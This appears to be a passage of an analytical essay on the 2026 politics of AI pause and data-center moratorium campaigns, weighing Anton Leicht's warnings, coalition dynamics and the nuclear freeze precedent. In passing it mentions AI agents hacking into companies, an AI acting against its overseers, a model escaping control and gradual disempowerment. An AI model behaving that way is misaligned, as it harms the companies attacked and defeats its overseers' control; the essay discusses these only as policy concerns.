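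Kenilworth was one of 142 protest sites in 42 states on 18 July 2026. A month earlier Humans First had planned rallies in at least 13 places, so the idea spread quickly. More than 30 people came to Kenilworth and about 50 to a protest in Imperial County, but only about a dozen each in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas. A skeptical observer in Charles Town, West Virginia, counted 12 to 15 and doubted that the event was conservative, because one protester chanted "No GOP data centers" (Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*). Howell's first planning hearing drew a bigger crowd than any of these five protests. Nobody published a national headcount, but if the average was between 12 and 50, the total was between about 1,700 and 7,100. The reported sites may not be typical, but the protests were clearly more impressive for their spread than for their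 size.

Kylie Kremer's group opposes a national moratorium and says each community should decide for itself. In the autumn it sent a bus across the country on a "Data Center Revolt" tour. Kremer, a senior adviser, said at a stop in Utah that the group did not oppose AI or technology and was "not even anti-data center", according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*. She complained that the world's richest companies got tax breaks while people living near the data centers got no say. This is a strong argument for local consent and against subsidies, but local control doesn't limit how many data centers the country builds, because towns that like the terms can still approve them.

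### The populist left and the moratorium as leverage

The Stop Data Centers Coalition wants such a limit. It launched on 11 June 2026 with a letter to Congress in which more than 520 organizations from 48 states called for a halt to new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. The environmental group Food & Water Watch coordinated the letter, and its partners range from Our Revolution, a progressive group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign, to environmental justice groups in North Carolina. They object to pollution, water use, electricity prices and "lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration", according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

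The coalition gives local campaigns national money and members and then lobbies for state and federal bans, including the moratorium bill that Sanders introduced in March. Its Indiana member had already worked with communities to stop at least a dozen proposals, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026).

It is less clear what would satisfy the coalition. An earlier letter, from December 2025, asked for a moratorium "until adequate regulations can be enacted" (Food & Water Watch). But the coalition's slogan is "No New Data Centers!", and the organizing director of Food & Water Watch said at the launch that people needed time to consider "not how, but if" the industry could operate responsibly. A strict law on water and electricity prices would meet the letter's demand for regulation but might not satisfy the call for no new data centers.

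*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes the moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control over AI. It argues that companies need land, power and permits, which local people can withhold, and that if enough places refuse at once, the companies have to bargain over things no town could win alone, such as who owns AI and who profits from it. PauseAI also sees a pause as a means to an end, but it wants to use the pause for something different.

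Opponents have leverage only if developers can't build elsewhere. After one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. Jacobin's strategy therefore needs a national ban, or at least bans in many states, and a fairly precise list of demands to seek in exchange for lifting them. The coalition has put more work into pursuing a ban than into drawing up those demands.

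Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI and politics, has a broader explanation of why moratoriums appeal to people. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), published on her site jasmi.news, she defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is both a normal technology and "an elite political project to be resisted." People who hold it see AI as something billionaires force on an unwilling public to lay off workers and watch everyone else. Telling them that ChatGPT is useful or that self-driving taxis prevent accidents doesn't persuade them, because they object to the change in society and to the people making it.

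Sun grants that moratoriums probably push construction to other countries, as her friends in AI argue. But most people don't know anyone at an AI company and can't influence what these companies build, so they use whatever leverage they can find. She also thinks AI safety researchers helped create the gap between themselves and the public. When she told some of them in early 2025 that she was interested in jobs, one replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms."

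Her account fits activists and politicians better than it fits some residents. Kremer accuses Washington of "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes senators as far apart politically as Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren complaining about the power of a few technology companies. The people at Howell's hearings also distrusted the developers, but many asked about wells, noise and power cuts, and they might have fought a large warehouse in much the same way.

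### Unions and creative workers

Unions have won enforceable limits on AI by negotiating with employers. In 2023 the Hollywood writers' union (WGA) and actors' union (SAG-AFTRA) went on strike, partly over AI. According to Understanding AI, the actors won control over whether studios make digital replicas of them, and payment if they do. Studios may not use generative AI to replace writers. They also can't make writers revise an AI-generated script, which would have let studios pay the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers can still use AI themselves if the company agrees.

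The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on a forecast. The union can enforce the contract whether AI turns out to be overrated or better than every screenwriter in Hollywood. But the contract doesn't help a freelance illustrator who has no union contract, or a graduate who never gets hired.

Beyond contract terms, the labor movement has no shared demand on AI. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, probably couldn't say clearly what he or she wanted from AI policy. Many in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance, he said, so they fight it one workplace or one city at a time. For example, union activists have slowed the arrival of driverless cars in Boston. A data center moratorium might slow automation in general, but it wouldn't protect any particular job.

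### Parents and religious groups

Parents' groups mainly worry that chatbots expose teenagers to sexual or violent material and make mental illness worse. Several speakers at the San Francisco march of March 2026 talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. These advocates want rules for products, and they have allies in both parties. The attorneys general of 44 states backed a 2024 bill to set up a commission on the use of AI to exploit children, and Hawley has called child safety the most immediate AI issue. Unlike people who campaign about the risk of extinction, these advocates can point to harm that has already happened. But product rules would not by themselves pause AI development, because a company could make its chatbot safe for teenagers and still train its next model.

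Religious opponents object more to the ambition behind the technology. Allen attacks "transhumanism", the belief that people can use technology to escape the limits of human nature, because he thinks Christians should reject any attempt to improve on God's creation. At the end of her bus tour, Kremer told a panel in Berkeley that machines could never have souls or consciousness, according to Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, supported the 2025 statement against superintelligence with an argument similar to PauseAI's. Hardin reported that he wanted AI tools that cure diseases but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

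### Extinction as a danger and as hype

Of the politicians on the populist left, Sanders has raised extinction risk most openly. When he announced his bill in March, he warned that AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy and "even our very survival as human beings on this planet." Humans First gives the danger less prominence. A version of its data center page lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk. Allen never believed AI would destroy humanity. He told Transformer that the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on, even if exaggerated.

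Some unions and religious groups have formally endorsed a ban on superintelligence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a prohibition much like the one in the 2025 statement. Its endorsers include Bannon, SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and several faith groups, according to the Future of Life Institute. Since the declaration has 33 principles, an endorsement is weak evidence of which ones an organization cares about. SAG-AFTRA's support seems sincere, because it also backed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

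People can also support a ban on superintelligence for reasons other than the risk of extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another supporter of the 2025 statement, said that by superintelligence, technology companies really mean AI that will "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising. Data center campaigners sometimes talk about the future of AI in a similar way. At a protest outside OpenAI's Washington office in April 2026, Matthew Shaw of the Coalition for Responsible Data Center Development said that a race to "replace humans with AI", by which he meant in their jobs, was consuming the planet's resources (Third Act (2026)).

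The open rejection comes mostly from the labor left and digital rights groups. Merchant's view that talk of extinction alienates some of his allies reflects a wider suspicion on the left that companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European group that studies the effects of automated systems, argues that talk of extinction shifts attention from immediate harms, which are harder to quantify, to "imagined catastrophes". The organizers of protests planned in at least 30 countries for 23 and 24 January 2027 accuse companies of using "AI hype" to look too big to fail. In Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers*, they claim that chatbots and AI agents have brought little besides higher water and power use, surveillance, disinformation and more efficient killing in war.

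That claim is hard to reconcile with the AI agents that hacked into companies in 2026 and with the left's own warnings about jobs. The December 2025 letter to Congress cited an AI executive's forecast that the technology could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Anyone who dismisses executives' warnings about extinction as marketing needs a reason to trust their forecasts about employment. One possible reason is that AI could be good enough for employers to cut jobs while still being far from able to kill everyone.

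## The prediction that the broader opposition will take over the pause demand

A voter who thinks talk of extinction is hype can still support a data center moratorium. Anton Leicht thinks this should worry the people most afraid of extinction. He published *Press Play To Continue* a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill in March 2026. Critics of a pause usually point to the economic and strategic harm it would do. Leicht writes for readers who would gladly accept that harm to prevent a catastrophe, and argues that the pause they are likely to get would be worse than none.

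### From a broad coalition to a bad law

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and Leicht argues that ideas shared by the populist left and the populist right rarely get that many. Figures such as Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, for instance on capping credit card interest rates, but little came of it. Leicht therefore thinks a pause could pass only if people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment and extinction all supported it together. He considers that unlikely, but possible after the kind of upheaval AI might soon cause.

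Such a coalition would then have to agree on the text of a bill. Nearly all of its other members would have bigger constituencies and stronger lobbies than the people worried about extinction, so those people would lose whenever priorities conflicted. The bill might stop construction but leave out the ban on exporting chips, or make AI products harder to release while still letting companies build stronger models for internal use. Members who joined over electricity prices wouldn't object to either omission.

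The electoral calendar makes this worse because politicians who hope to run for president want an achievement before the primaries. They could have a national moratorium ready by then, but a treaty would take much longer, since a single country that refused to sign could attract the investment. Leicht expects the politicians to pass the moratorium, campaign on having beaten big tech, and promise to deal with other countries later.

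But the computing power, money and researchers would then regroup abroad, and the new host countries would have learned from the American backlash to keep the work out of voters' control. Leicht would see this as a loss because he thinks AI development has gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected, and he prefers the current arrangement to a new one. Several private companies compete at the frontier, so neither a government nor a monopolist controls it, and democracies control most of the supply chain.

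### Which steps hold up

The claim about votes is the easiest to accept. One forecaster with a strong track record told Understanding AI that the Sanders bill had a "less than zero" chance of passing. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, written by a pause advocate, argues that Leicht treats the political climate as fixed even though, according to the polling firm Blue Rose, AI is gaining salience faster than any other issue. If enough voters and lawmakers came to fear extinction, a pause would depend less on allies with other priorities.

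A commenter on the same post argues that a pause is too big a demand to succeed by accident. The commenter thinks Congress would pass one only if it broadly accepted that AI might replace humanity, and that it would then pass a serious version. That seems right about a treaty but less convincing about a ban on construction, since Howell Township adopted one without taking a position on whether AI might replace humanity.

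Leicht's inference that a bigger group will control the details of a bill is weaker than it looks. Big groups fight over the parts that affect them, and few people angry about well water have an opinion on chip exports. If the export ban is dropped, the likelier cause is that a chip company lobbies against it and the rest of the coalition doesn't defend it. Safety campaigners could try to prevent that, for example by making the ban a condition of their support. The Sanders bill included an export ban from the start, but that is limited evidence against Leicht, because Sanders himself fears extinction and the bill hasn't been through the bargaining that worries Leicht.

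The timing problem is harder to answer. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that America's national security officials will oppose a pause that binds only the United States, and that the president will either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied in the comments that this requires officials strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years but unable or unwilling to kill it, and a president who resists the pressure that had just persuaded 60 senators. He is right that a treaty looks unlikely to come about this way. A veto seems more likely, though, and it would prevent the harmful law as well as the pause.

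The conclusion that a partial pause is worse than none depends mostly on what happens abroad. A moratorium with none of the clauses the safety campaigners wanted could still help them if other countries needed many years to catch up and researchers used that time well. Leicht gives no estimate of how long the industry would take to regroup. He praises the current supply chain as "the most complex value chain in history", which suggests that rebuilding the industry elsewhere could take a while. However, companies already build some large data centers abroad, and the moratorium would give them a reason to build more.

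His conclusion also depends on the present course being fairly safe, which pause advocates deny. Leicht sees competition between several companies as a set of checks and balances, while pause advocates see it as the cause of the race. Democratic control of the supply chain matters little to someone who expects extinction whichever country builds superintelligence. Such a person could reasonably accept a flawed moratorium that gained only a year or two, and *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* mentions that some safety campaigners would. Leicht's argument is therefore less persuasive to the readers he wrote it for than to someone who thinks the danger is serious but probably manageable.

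The advocate also called it "silly" to treat a pause as a reshuffled deck, since the purpose is to buy time to improve the situation. Leicht admitted that he had not explained the idea well, and added that a pause would frighten investors so badly that today's AI companies might not survive in their current form. Later developers would know that advanced AI was possible, and might look for methods that needed fewer giant data centers, partly to avoid being noticed. This is plausible, but it requires a financial crash followed by a technical breakthrough.

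### Whether staying out would help

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* calls it odd that Leicht expects safety campaigners to have enough influence to popularize a pause but too little to shape it. Leicht replied in a comment that this combination was quite likely, because helping to spread a slogan is much easier than persuading a mass movement to adopt a costly international policy. That seems right, since many groups have made an idea popular without controlling what a legislature then did with it.

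But it raises a problem for Leicht's advice. "Stop AI" is an obvious idea, as the commenter pointed out, and angry people would think of it without help. Leicht agrees that an anti-AI movement will form whatever the safety campaigners do. If so, they can't prevent a bad moratorium by staying away, and they would give up any small influence they might have had over its text.

Leicht's remaining reason for safety campaigners to stay away is that they could damage their own position by tying it to a populist bill, which worries him more than the damage they might do to the broader movement. Moderates could then show they were not against technology by condemning the pause, and might ignore the fear of extinction along with it. He also denies that moderates would benefit from the contrast with a more radical group, as moderates in other movements sometimes do.

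### The case against building a movement at all

Leicht had opposed a popular campaign before there was a moratorium bill. Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would get stuck on outdated demands, because the technology and the policies that might make it safer keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations in training, would already have been asking for something unworkable.

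Both numbers appear in PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal, so the example is fair. A small expert group can revise a threshold quickly, but thousands of people who have marched for it may feel betrayed if it changes. Leicht adds that road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. A fall in the risk of extinction can't be seen in this way, so leaders have no agreed way to justify changing their demand. The movement's demands would then gradually come to reflect anger at big tech or worry about the environment.

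PauseAI dropped its call for countries to pause alone, but a small organization can change its demands more easily than the mass movement it hopes to become.

Leicht also warned that organized support would make real support look fake. His example was a proposal in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws. The Senate removed it in 2025 with 99 votes. Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had opposed it, and lawmakers believed the two spoke for ordinary voters. A few thousand protesters matter to a politician mainly as a sign that many more people agree with them. If the politician learns that a foundation paid to organize them, he or she may also ignore later protests that nobody paid for.

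Humans First became a test of this warning within a year, when the industry's allies called the group astroturf. The charge didn't stop candidates in the November elections from promising to restrict data centers. Politicians can judge public opposition from polls, election results and crowded township meetings, so they don't have to rely on one group's account of itself. The warning still applies more strongly to extinction risk, because there are fewer independent signs that voters care about it.

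Leicht's other worry was that a movement's worst moments would damage the experts, because most people know little else about AI safety. Fournes has said that people like Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position, which is some evidence that experts share this worry. It also suggests that a prominent expert can manage the problem without asking the movement to stop. Keeping that distance would be harder for a policy organization that took money from the same funder as the protesters.

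### What Leicht would do instead

In 2025 Leicht wanted experts to keep doing the detailed work, with political help from groups that each spoke for a particular constituency. He admired Encode, a youth organization that had made progress on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could speak for workers or artists. None of them would claim to represent AI safety as a whole, so opponents would find it harder to take them over or to blame other safety groups for their mistakes.

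By 2026 Leicht had a policy to go with this. Governments would begin by requiring transparency and safety reports from AI companies, protecting whistleblowers, and hiring officials who could understand what the companies disclosed. They would then build a closely supervised market of independent auditors to check whether companies kept their promises. When audits revealed a problem the market wouldn't fix, lawmakers would write a narrow rule to deal with it. He thinks governments could do this within months to years.

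Leicht's plan can pass in pieces, and unlike a treaty, each piece is useful even if the next never passes. But the pause advocate asks what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build. Leicht deliberately leaves the final stage open because he thinks nobody knows enough yet to specify it. If the company must stop, its rivals and other countries would have to stop too, and his plan would face the same international problem as the pause. By then the government would at least have better evidence and more staff. Whether that is worth the wait depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and the pause advocate thinks campaigners have already wasted three years.

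### A politician who wants to ban AI

*Artificial Debates*, a 2026 essay on political science and AI, also predicts that someone else will take up the pause movement's cause. The writer, who grew up in Hungary and has seen populism succeed there, expects it to be an ambitious politician rather than a loose coalition arguing over a bill. The politician would notice how many people dislike AI and build a professional movement around a demand to ban it.

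The essay gives three reasons for this prediction. First, a radical slogan is easier to communicate than a careful policy, and since the rise of social media, elite disapproval no longer holds it back much. Second, many voters are ready for it. The writer cites a British survey in which two groups with little enthusiasm for AI made up 45 percent of the population. Third, almost nobody has made a positive case for the technology. The industry and its critics both talk about lost jobs, new weapons and extinction, so a populist can ask why anyone is building AI. The writer points out that the United States banned alcohol for 13 years even though many people liked it.

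Under this forecast, the pause movement might get the law it wants from a politician who has little interest in its reasons. But the forecast assumes that people who are worried about AI are also ready to vote on it. The politicians who have benefited from the issue so far have also been more cautious than the essay predicts. The Democrats who won in November had promised to pause or curb data centers. For now, restricting unpopular data centers seems easier to promise than banning a product that, by the essay's own count, half of Americans use, though a presidential primary may reward someone bolder.

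In a 2023 comment on the pause debate, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried that the movement would change from within. He imagined two futures for the people who worked on AI safety. In one, they would become the community that knew the most about advanced AI systems, attract the best young researchers, and be ready to help governments write regulation when the public demanded it. In the other, they would come to resemble environmentalists who oppose nuclear power. They would reach more people but drive away many of the most competent researchers, and the rules they won would be "messy and full of holes" because they put making a statement first.

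Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both pictures, and he supported public advocacy for strong rules as long as it left the first future open. One person replied that the comparison to environmentalism could just as easily be flattering, since that movement had built broad alliances, won national laws and helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Another thought that the decline Ngo described had taken at least five years, which might be too slow to matter for AI. Holly Elmore's public criticism of people who take jobs at AI companies is the kind of behavior Ngo feared. Showing that it has driven any researchers away from safety work would require evidence about the researchers themselves.

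### Factions that don't unite

Kai Williams, who reported on the Sanders bill for Understanding AI, doubts that the opponents of AI will form an effective coalition in the first place. He thinks the bill could bring them together, because it would give local campaigners a break from construction and everyone else some leverage over what Congress did next. But he thinks it more likely that the industry will keep growing despite its unpopularity.

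His best evidence is that some of these groups have been campaigning against each other, even though they may agree about data centers. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's vetoed AI safety bill, was competing for a seat in Congress with Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

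Local campaigns also have narrow targets. Understanding AI cites a Wired report that many factories making servers and electrical equipment for data centers face almost no opposition. A movement that wanted to stop AI would presumably object to those factories too.

Williams and Leicht disagree less than they appear to, since both doubt that the full coalition will form. If it doesn't, Congress passes no moratorium and the pause movement fails for lack of support. Leicht's warning is about the less likely case in which the coalition succeeds. But the factions can change what "pause" means without uniting. By the time Williams wrote, legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centers, and each state can pass its own ban without any agreement in Washington about superintelligence.

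### The nuclear freeze as a precedent

Like advocates of an AI pause, a small group of arms control experts in the early 1980s needed rival powers to agree to their demand and millions of people to support it. Randall Forsberg, an American researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *How to Save the World*, a study of citizen campaigns on nuclear weapons, Meyer observes that movements form around demands simple enough to fit on a placard, and that their members often understand those demands in very different ways.

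The nuclear freeze campaign grew much faster than PauseAI has. In November 1980 voters backed the freeze in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts where it was on the ballot. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and some cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate, and it won in nine of the ten states. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149.

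A House vote could not bind the president, let alone the Soviet Union, and the Republican-controlled Senate blocked the resolution. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost to Ronald Reagan in a landslide. Press attention had already fallen sharply. In 1987 the campaign merged with another peace group.

The United States and the Soviet Union never signed the freeze that Forsberg proposed. But in April 1982 Reagan, who had come to office attacking arms control agreements, began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The two countries signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and another on long-range weapons in 1991. In the meantime, as Meyer notes, American military spending rose and NATO put new nuclear missiles in Europe.

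If Leicht's mechanism were general, the larger groups that joined the nuclear freeze campaign should have changed its demand to suit their own interests. They included churches, nurses and teachers, and many had never taken a position on defense before. Yet the demand kept its most important detail, which was that both sides had to freeze. Vermont's town meetings voted for this in 1982, as Forsberg had proposed. The condition was probably part of the appeal, because polls found that most Americans supported a freeze but not one that locked in a Soviet advantage. Requiring an AI pause to be international may likewise win votes, since it addresses the worry about losing to China.

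The pressure to settle for less came mainly from the government. Meyer argues that protest declines when officials appear able to manage the problem, even if they haven't solved it. Reagan's return to arms control and his softer language made the freeze seem less urgent. Governments can make such concessions while giving up little. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, they continued testing underground, and the number of tests went up. A president who offers audits and safety talks might therefore be a greater threat to an AI pause campaign than allies who care about water.

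People who study the freeze disagree about how much it achieved. The University of Notre Dame (2025), in its journal Peace Policy, credits the freeze and disarmament campaigns with helping to end the arms race. Meyer argues that the effect was more indirect, because the revival of arms control gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room to continue the reforms that ended the Cold War. A contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an online discussion, puts the influence of protest at 20 to 40 percent for Reagan's change of direction and only 5 to 15 percent for the later treaties. These figures are rough guesses, since nobody can measure that influence. Reagan himself feared nuclear war and claimed that his military buildup would force the Soviets to negotiate, so he might have sought agreements without the protests.

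All these estimates count the partial result as a gain. This doesn't refute Leicht, because his argument is about what happens when one country stops and the others don't, and neither superpower froze alone. The freeze is evidence about whether allies distort a demand, but not about whether AI companies would move abroad.

The nuclear freeze campaign bears on the warning about manufactured support. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence of Soviet control, and the House passed the freeze resolution in May 1983. The false accusation did not destroy the movement's credibility with Congress. Safety campaigners who secretly funded a protest group would have a weaker defense against such an accusation, because it would be at least partly true.

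The freeze is an imperfect precedent. Its supporters may have disagreed about weapons policy, but nearly all feared nuclear war. The broader opposition to AI has no such common fear, so it would more easily trade away a bill's provisions on extinction. The freeze also needed only two governments to agree, and both already owned the weapons. An AI treaty would have to bind private companies and any country that could build or buy enough chips.

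The freeze also had better connections. George Kennan, the diplomat who had shaped American policy toward the Soviet Union, and former CIA director William Colby both supported it. American and Soviet physicists worked on arms control. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, a firsthand account, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) attribute major changes in global policy to long struggles by "coalitions of key players and advocates." *Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that an AI pause has few elite political allies and predicts that protests will do more to raise public awareness than to bring about a halt.

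Local power may be the most important difference. A Vermont town that voted for the freeze had no power over missiles, so its residents could get what they wanted only through an agreement between Washington and Moscow. A Michigan township can stop a data center by itself, and once it has, many of its residents have what they wanted and little reason to keep campaigning for a treaty.

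## The case for joining the two movements

Advocates of an alliance see residents who fight data centers as the voters the pause movement lacks, though these residents may lose interest in AI once they have blocked a project. Alex McCoy, who headed the left-wing side of Humans First in the spring of 2026, makes the political case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He expects Congress to act on AI one way or another, and thinks the organized groups that take part will shape the law. If people worried about AI safety stay out of politics, he argues, the law will leave out their concerns. He also thinks persuasion alone will never match the industry's money, so the safety movement needs allies with members and votes.

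Leicht is wary of taking the subject to people who lack the background to contribute, an attitude McCoy calls "anti-politics." Leicht also fears that bigger allies would push the risk of extinction out of a bill. Transformer answers that the public already ranked extinction last among its worries about AI in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, so the issue may need a coalition to get into a bill at all.

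McCoy's allies would still have to support a limit on training runs, which does little for them directly. A nurses' union, for example, can get rules on AI in hospitals without one. It might back a limit anyway if safety groups helped it with the hospital rules, since coalitions often work through such exchanges. But the safety groups would have to make their help conditional on that support, and have enough help to offer. Otherwise organized groups will shape the law, as McCoy says, but the law will cover AI in hospitals without limiting training runs.

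John Sherman is more concerned with how people come to care about extinction. He worked in television and video production in Baltimore and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in TIME. He had a brief job at the Center for AI Safety that ended over inflammatory remarks, and he now runs two groups that explain the danger to the public. Extinction remains his main concern, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

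The article illustrates this with a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office and about a data center being built behind the school. He doesn't know what his teenager does on ChatGPT, and his daughter at college is thinking of dropping out to work in construction. Sherman would start with what already worries each of them, and would rather they hear about it from neighbors than from outside experts.

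A campaign about children and chatbots helps the case for a pause only if public concern spreads to advanced AI more broadly. Britain's Online Safety Act is probably the best precedent for those who expect it to. The campaign for the Act drew much of its force from the death of Molly Russell, a teenager whose father blamed Instagram's algorithm, and the law went far beyond her case. Ministers have since added new offenses and extended it to AI chatbots. But the law has only spread from some online products to others. It doesn't stop a company from training a more capable model, and a campaign that starts with children and chatbots could also fail to produce limits on training.

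### Whether it is all one problem

Some advocates believe that job loss, concentrated power and loss of control are one problem at different stages. If they are right, campaigning on one of these issues is much less of a detour from the others. McCoy calls worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers symptoms. He says the disease is a small group of investors and executives gathering unchecked power, and he thinks people who fear extinction are fighting it too. PauseAI UK similarly presents the risks as a spectrum along which society moves as AI becomes more powerful.

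Loss of bargaining power connects the stages. Workers can strike because employers need them, and governments need people too. If AI systems did nearly all the work, a strike would achieve nothing, and any promise to share the proceeds would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the systems. Researchers call this slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment. At the last stage, nobody controls the systems. Someone worried about layoffs can therefore come to support a pause without imagining a machine that decides to kill people.

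A reader commenting on the Transformer article denied that the last stage follows from the others. Loss of control means that an AI acts against the people overseeing it, which could presumably happen in a country with full employment. The reader has a point. Public ownership of AI companies might answer the complaint about billionaires, but the public would then own a system that nobody could control. The one-problem view leads to a pause on frontier AI only for people who think that making AI more capable itself causes the harm. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that a coalition formed against the use of AI may not object much to its development.

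### What general hostility could do

A writer on LessWrong goes further and argues that public dislike of AI can be useful even when it rests on the "wrong" concerns, such as artists' rights or the environment. The post describes three ways this can happen.

Public hostility toward an industry can encourage people with leverage over it to act. In the early twentieth century, American journalists attacked the big industrial trusts partly because readers resented the trusts and bought the papers. Those stories made it easier for Theodore Roosevelt to break up the trusts. An AI researcher who leaks a document can likewise expect more support from a public that distrusts the industry, as the surge of support after Coxon's warning in September shows. But this can lead to a pause only if the insider reveals something about the danger of frontier AI and the public believes it. People who think superintelligence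 is a marketing story would welcome a leak about layoffs but might dismiss one about a model escaping control.

Companies also try to appease an unfriendly public. BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. The writer admits that this was often just public relations, but thinks activists and regulators can hold companies to what they say. Hassabis's "I think so" is the nearest equivalent in the pause campaign. Such statements matter only if a company suffers for breaking them, and Anthropic's decision to drop its own pledge suggests that the consequences are still minor.

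Finally, public opposition can create friction in government. Public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, as when Trump failed to repeal Obamacare in his first term. Cities can ban facial recognition, as San Francisco and Boston did, and a state attorney general can open an investigation to please voters. Even failed attempts have some effect, because a company that knows it is unpopular will expect more of them and may spend more on safety, or at least on its image.

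This friction has to fall on training to slow frontier AI, but most of the writer's examples concern products or the siting of data centers. A treaty is even harder, because voters can block a bill or a building, but governments have to negotiate a treaty, set up inspections and pay for them. General hostility doesn't help much with that. The writer doesn't promise a pause, and treats bans and mass protests as possible side effects of a campaign for friction.

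One commenter thought even this modest plan would backfire, because uninformed attacks on AI art had driven people to Reddit's main forum for speeding up AI. The writer replied that the forum had only about 13,000 members, which suggests there haven't been many such converts.

### Moral stigma as a brake on research

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a more drastic prediction in a 2023 essay for a contest about the chance of AGI by 2043. He argued that forecasters focused on the technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would keep coming. He thought that lost jobs, AI sex products and AI-assisted violence were likely to make the public see AI development as evil, and that this could slow it more than a formal moratorium would.

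AI researchers are used to high status and have little experience of public hatred, Miller wrote, and they can easily move to well-paid jobs in cybersecurity or games. Investors would avoid AI companies, as many already avoid tobacco and weapons. The stigma would then spread to suppliers, until chip sellers, banks and even landlords refused to deal with anyone in the field. Laws would also become easier to pass and enforce. Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons after the public saw what mustard gas did in the First World War. Miller also expected people who thought AGI was evil to report secret projects.

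Such stigma would affect the people and money behind frontier AI more directly than anything in the LessWrong post. But it would have to attach to building more capable systems. Disgust at a sex robot might ruin the firm that sells it without affecting the lab that trained the underlying model. The stigma would also have to drive most researchers out, and tobacco and weapons companies have carried on for decades despite the disapproval Miller describes. The researchers who mind disapproval most may also be the cautious ones, in which case the reckless ones would remain at the companies.

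Finally, the stigma would have to be global, or researchers and investors could go where people admire them. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about products that use AI, compared with 34 percent of Americans.

In his essay, Miller took no position on whether such a backlash would be good. In the comments, he said he hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not enough to put researchers or executives in physical danger. A reader doubted that anyone could aim for exactly that amount. That seems correct, since no organization controls how much the public hates an industry.

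### The London march of 28 February 2026

The London march was a small practical test of the alliance view. PauseAI UK organized it with Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and Pull the Plug, a new group started by a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The official demand was close to PauseAI's usual one. On its event page, PauseAI called on the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", meaning a conditional pause checked by independent auditors. Pull the Plug, however, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops.

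The publicity varied more than the demand. That page called the event an "AI Safety March", but PauseAI also advertised it as the "March Against the Machines". A separate sign-up form, *March Against The Machines* (2026), began by describing how AI was already changing the way people work, write and talk to each other.

The two main turnout figures, 300 and 500, don't conflict, and both come at least partly from organizers. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 people at the event's peak, and PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including an assembly after the march. Evans (2026), who mocked the event in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, put the crowd at the opening rally at 100. The volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands",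 which no other account supports.

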